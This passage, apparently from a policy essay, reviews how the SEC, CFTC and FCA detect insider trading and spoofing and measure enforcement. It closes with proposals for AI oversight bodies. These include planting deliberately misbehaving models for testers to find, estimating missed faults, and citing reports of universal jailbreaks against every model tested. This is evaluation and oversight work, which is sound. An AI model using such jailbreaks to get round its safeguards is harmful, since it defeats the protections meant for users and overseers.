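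The SEC credits other cases to its Analysis and Detection Center, the team that uses ARTEMIS to look for suspicious traders. In July 2022 the SEC charged nine people over three insider-trading schemes that the center had found, with combined gains of more than $6.8 million. A jury convicted one of them, former member of Congress Stephen Buyer, in 2023 of trading ahead of two corporate deals. A conviction is good evidence that a particular alert was right, but we can't tell from convictions how many alerts were wrong.

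The SEC's earnings-per-share initiative searches company accounts instead of trades. Companies usually report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so 13.4 cents becomes 13 and 13.5 becomes 14. A company at 13.4 can add a cent to its reported earnings with a tiny accounting adjustment. If nobody did this, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the tenths of a cent about 10% of the time. The academics Joseph Grundfest and Nadya Malenko found that 4 appeared noticeably less often.

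The SEC has not disclosed exactly what its own software looks for. It announced the first two cases from the initiative in September 2020, in which Interface, a flooring company, paid $5 million and Fulton Financial, a bank, paid $1.5 million. Three more companies had settled by February 2023, bringing the total to $24.5 million. These sums are modest, but the same test could also show whether the practice is becoming rarer, because the missing 4s should reappear if companies stop adjusting their figures. Anyone can check for this pattern in public records, which is true of few other kinds of misconduct.

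### Spoofing cases and the JPMorgan settlement

The CFTC could pursue spoofing without waiting for a new database, because futures exchanges already had records that identified the account behind each order. It still needed a clearer law, which Congress passed in 2010, and people to look for offenders. The agency brought its first case under the new law in 2013. Its annual reports count spoofing together with other manipulation, and list 26 such cases in fiscal 2018 and 16 in each of the next two years.

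That activity has since almost stopped. Asaro, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *CFTC Enforcement Under the Trump Administration*, found only one spoofing case between 20 January 2025 and early April 2026, a $200,000 settlement over more than 400 instances.

The CFTC also moved its surveillance analysts into the enforcement division during the first Trump administration and out again in May 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. The agency brought cases more often while the analysts sat with the investigators, as one would expect if the two groups work better together. But it also set up a spoofing task force in 2018 and lost many employees in 2025, so moving the analysts may have made little difference.

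JPMorgan Chase agreed to the largest spoofing settlement, $920 million, on 29 September 2020. The CFTC found that the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures over at least eight years, starting in 2008. It also found that the bank had misled investigators in its early answers.

In 2013, partway through that period, the CFTC closed a five-year investigation into the silver market. Its staff had spent about 7,000 hours on it and found no viable basis for a case against any firm. The JPMorgan settlement therefore shows both that the CFTC became better at finding spoofing and that it had earlier missed a great deal of it.

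### Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the flash crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of using a program that placed large sell orders in the E-Mini and kept moving them so that nobody could trade against them. On the day of the crash, they said, these orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell, and the program changed them more than 19,000 times. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home detention.

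By July 2010, the CFTC had the records it needed to find him, and the exchange had warned him that year that it expected traders to enter orders in good faith. But the investigators were trying to explain why buyers had disappeared, and apparently did not search for one person's misleading orders. An outside trader noticed the pattern while studying data from the day of the crash and reported it to the CFTC through a lawyer.

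Finding Sarao sooner would not necessarily have changed the official explanation of the crash. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) concluded that his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused it. Prosecutors themselves said that he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., shortly before prices fell fastest. He still broke the law that day and on many others.

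Informants like the one in this case are now a large part of the CFTC's work. The agency pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties their information helps it collect. The CFTC's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that it owed them about $400 million in September 2025, more than the $365 million Congress had given it for the year. At those rates, $400 million corresponds to penalties of between $1.3 billion and $4 billion. No public figure shows how much the agency's own software has brought in, so nobody can compare that amount with what informants have brought in.

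### How long official reports took

Better data should help officials explain a disruption sooner. The table shows the number of days between each of three stock market disruptions and the main official report on it.

| Disruption | Report published | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 30 September 2010 | 147 |
| Sharp price swings, 24 August 2015 | 29 December 2015 | 127 |
| GameStop trading restrictions, 28 January 2021 | 18 October 2021 | 263 |

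In January 2021, small investors drove up the price of GameStop, a video game retailer, and several brokers temporarily stopped customers from buying more shares. By then the SEC had MIDAS, its market data system, and the first data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It still took 79% longer to report on these events than it had taken to report on the 2010 flash crash, when it had neither.

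This is a crude measure. The 2021 report covered short selling, options, clearing and the payments that brokers receive for sending orders to particular trading firms. The 2015 report was a staff research note on a single day. The SEC also changed chairmen in April 2021, and no law set a deadline for any of the three reports. The choice of document also affects the measure, since the staff published preliminary findings on the flash crash after only 12 days.

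Dates also don't show differences in quality. The GameStop report gives the number of individual accounts trading the stock each day, which rose from fewer than 10,000 in early January to nearly 900,000 by January 27. The SEC could not have produced such a count in 2010.

A fairer test of a data system is how long staff wait for usable data. The CAT's original timetable cut that wait from about 100 days in 2010 to a week. In March 2026 the SEC gave the operators one more day. CAT LLC expects this change and a similar delay for unprocessed data to save up to $2 million a year combined. Analysis, drafting and approval now take up nearly all the time before a report appears.

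### Evidence from prices and budgets

Some researchers look for traces of misconduct in prices instead of counting cases. Britain's FCA publishes a market cleanliness statistic, the proportion of takeover announcements that follow an unusual rise in the target company's share price. For each takeover, analysts estimate how the share price normally moves with the rest of the market and check whether it rose significantly more than expected in the two days before the announcement. If insiders are buying, more takeovers should show such a rise.

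The statistic fell from about 30% in 2009 to about 15% in 2013. The British regulator began winning criminal convictions for insider trading during those years, so deterrence is a plausible cause. The FCA's current surveillance system came into use only in 2018, so it does not explain the fall.

An unusual price rise before a takeover bid does not prove that anyone broke the law. Newspapers may have guessed that a bid was coming, or an analyst may have worked it out from public information. Insider trading can also happen without an unusual rise, because an insider who buys few shares may not move the price. Chance also affects the published figure because there are so few takeovers. In a year with 60 takeovers and a true rate of 15%, the figure would usually fall between 6% and 24%. A change of five points from one year to the next could therefore easily be due to chance, although a fall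 by half over four years is harder to explain that way.

Del Guercio, Odders-White and Ready (2017) used a similar method to study the US in *The Deterrent Effect of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Enforcement Intensity on Illegal Insider Trading*. They measured how much of a share's response to news came before the announcement. If a share rises from $20 to $21 before a takeover announcement and then to $25, a fifth of the $5 gain came early. They compared these early moves with the SEC's resources and enforcement activity, and found that the moves were smaller when enforcement was more intense. This is some of the best evidence that SEC enforcement deters insider trading. But markets changed in many other ways over the same years, and the study does not separate the effect of better data from that of more lawyers.

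Other studies look at budgets and offices. *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) compares securities regulators' staff and budgets across countries, adjusting for population and the size of the economy. Countries with better-resourced regulators tended to have larger and more active stock markets, but this could be because large markets can pay for large regulators. *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) avoids that problem by comparing companies within the US. Companies close to an SEC office were less likely to have to correct their accounts later.

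No published study appears to isolate the effect of MIDAS or the CAT. Such a study would be difficult now because, according to the SEC, the CAT is the only source of order records across all markets, which leaves no similar group of brokers outside it for comparison. But brokers joined in phases from June 2020, so if the SEC had planned for it, researchers could have compared misconduct at firms already reporting with misconduct at similar firms that had not started. An AI body that phases in a reporting duty could arrange such a comparison at almost no cost if it decides what to measure before the first phase.

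### The fall in cases in 2025 and 2026

The SEC and the CFTC have both brought far fewer cases since the change of administration in January 2025. The table shows the SEC's totals for its last three fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| SEC actions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone cases | 431 | 303 | 235 |
| Follow-on cases, after a conviction or court order | 93 | 69 | 113 |
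| Cases against companies that failed to file reports | 59 | 84 | 0 |
| Total | 583 | 456 | 348 |

Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen noted that the 2025 total was the lowest in at least 20 years. The SEC (2026) then reported a further fall of 24%, or only 6% without the cases over missing reports. Standalone cases fell by 22%. That figure is probably the best guide to the decline, since standalone cases are the ones that need a new investigation.

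The 2025 total also combines two periods with very different filing rates. According to Katten's *Fewer Actions, Sharper Focus*, the SEC brought only 192 of that year's actions after 20 January 2025. That works out to about 2.4 actions a day before the inauguration and 0.8 a day afterward. In fiscal 2026 the SEC filed almost one a day, slightly more than the post-inauguration rate, even though the annual total fell.

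Much of the decline was a choice. In its release, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC accused its previous leadership of an "unprecedented rush" to file cases before the inauguration. It also criticized a campaign against poor recordkeeping that had produced 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022. An agency that stops bringing such cases will file fewer, even if it can detect fraud as well as before.

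But the SEC's capacity fell too. Its enforcement division lost 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) puts the division's funding at $694 million in 2025 and an estimated $607 million in 2026, a cut of 13%. The SEC says fraud cases can take two years or more to produce results. If so, many of the cases it filed in 2026 began before those employees left, and the effect of their departure may not show until 2027 or later.

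The SEC's leaders now play down the totals. Atkins called actions and penalties important measures of activity but "not the only or most telling measures." He is right, but the other figures in the SEC's announcement do not measure detection either. They include the amount returned to investors ($731 million) and the share of standalone cases that charged an individual (two-thirds). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) suggests that the SEC's leaders see the past year as a starting point and want the enforcement division to do more.

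The fall at the CFTC was much steeper. The agency brought 58 cases in fiscal 2024. It had published no total for fiscal 2025 when Paul, Weiss reviewed the year, but Asaro and colleagues counted 11 cases between 20 January 2025 and 9 April 2026. By the dates they give, nine were in fiscal 2025 and two in fiscal 2026. NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) found that the CFTC brought nearly 80% fewer cases in 2025 than its average for the previous decade, while its staff was 21% below average.

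Cases fell almost four times as far as staffing, so a staff shortage probably doesn't explain the whole decline. By May 2025 the CFTC had closed half of its open matters, several hundred in all, mainly to concentrate on fraud and manipulation. Vacancies among the commissioners may have slowed new cases, but Mondaq's *Shifting Enforcement Priorities at the CFTC and the SEC* points out that the agency also had only two commissioners in late 2021 and still brought many cases.

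Looking at the kinds of case an agency says it still wants to bring can help separate changes in policy from losses of capacity. The CFTC's enforcement director listed spoofing among his priorities in March 2026, but the agency had brought only one spoofing case in more than a year. It also had no enforcement lawyers left in Chicago, where the main US futures exchange is based. The evidence suggests some loss of capacity, though a single year of spoofing cases is a small sample. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to investigate how the staff cuts had affected enforcement, Banking Dive reported.

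### What an AI body could measure from its first day

The CFTC's financial report also shows how easily an agency can end up reporting numbers that wouldn't change if its surveillance stopped working. One of its objectives is to focus surveillance on the areas where fraud and manipulation are most likely. Its indicator for this objective is the number of times its whistleblower staff took part in public events, which was five in fiscal 2025. It measures cooperation with other enforcement authorities by counting meetings, which fell from 106 to 57.

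An AI oversight body could do better by keeping a few simple records from the start, while it still has few cases.

| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | When an incident happened, when the developer noticed and when the body learned of it | Nobody can date an incident that stays hidden |
| Detection | Share of deliberately planted faults that testers find | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
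| Accuracy | Share of findings that a second reviewer rejects | Colleagues may be too lenient |
| Fixes | Findings the developer fixed, confirmed by a new test | Testers may concentrate on faults that are easy to fix |
| Access | What the body asked for, what it got and how long it waited | A timid body asks for little and gets all of it |
| Origin | Whether a test, a developer's report or an informant revealed the problem | Several sources may have contributed |

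Delay is the easiest of these to start with, because it needs only the dates when an incident occurred, was noticed and was reported. In the Medicare breach, those dates would have shown that OpenAI took longer to notice the intrusion than to report it.

Planted faults address the problem in the formula at the start of this section, because the body knows how many there are. The body could train small models to behave badly in certain situations, mix them with normal models and ask testers to find them. If testers find 14 of 20 this year and 17 of 20 next year, they have probably improved, though chance could easily explain the difference.

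A body can also estimate how many real faults its testers miss. Two teams test the same model separately and compare their lists. If the first finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one team finds 30 faults and the other 20, with 10 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's faults, so it probably found about a third of all faults, which makes the total about 60. Together the teams have found 40 different faults, so about 20 remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some faults are obvious and both teams find those, so the body should treat it as a minimum.

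AI bodies already publish some results, but mostly about the models they test rather than their own performance. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said its testers had found universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards, in every system they tested. But the jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one for biological questions rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

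That comparison is more informative than a count of jailbreaks, which would have shown one success against each model. It still depends on the testers, since a more skilled team would need less time. The institute could allow for this by having each new team repeat an old test before starting on a new model.

The first regular figures on incidents should come from California. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. A rise in reported incidents in the second year could mean that AI systems had become more dangerous, that developers were searching harder, or that more companies had understood the law. If the office also published how long developers took to discover each incident and how many of their agents' runs they had checked, readers would have some basis for choosing among these explanations.
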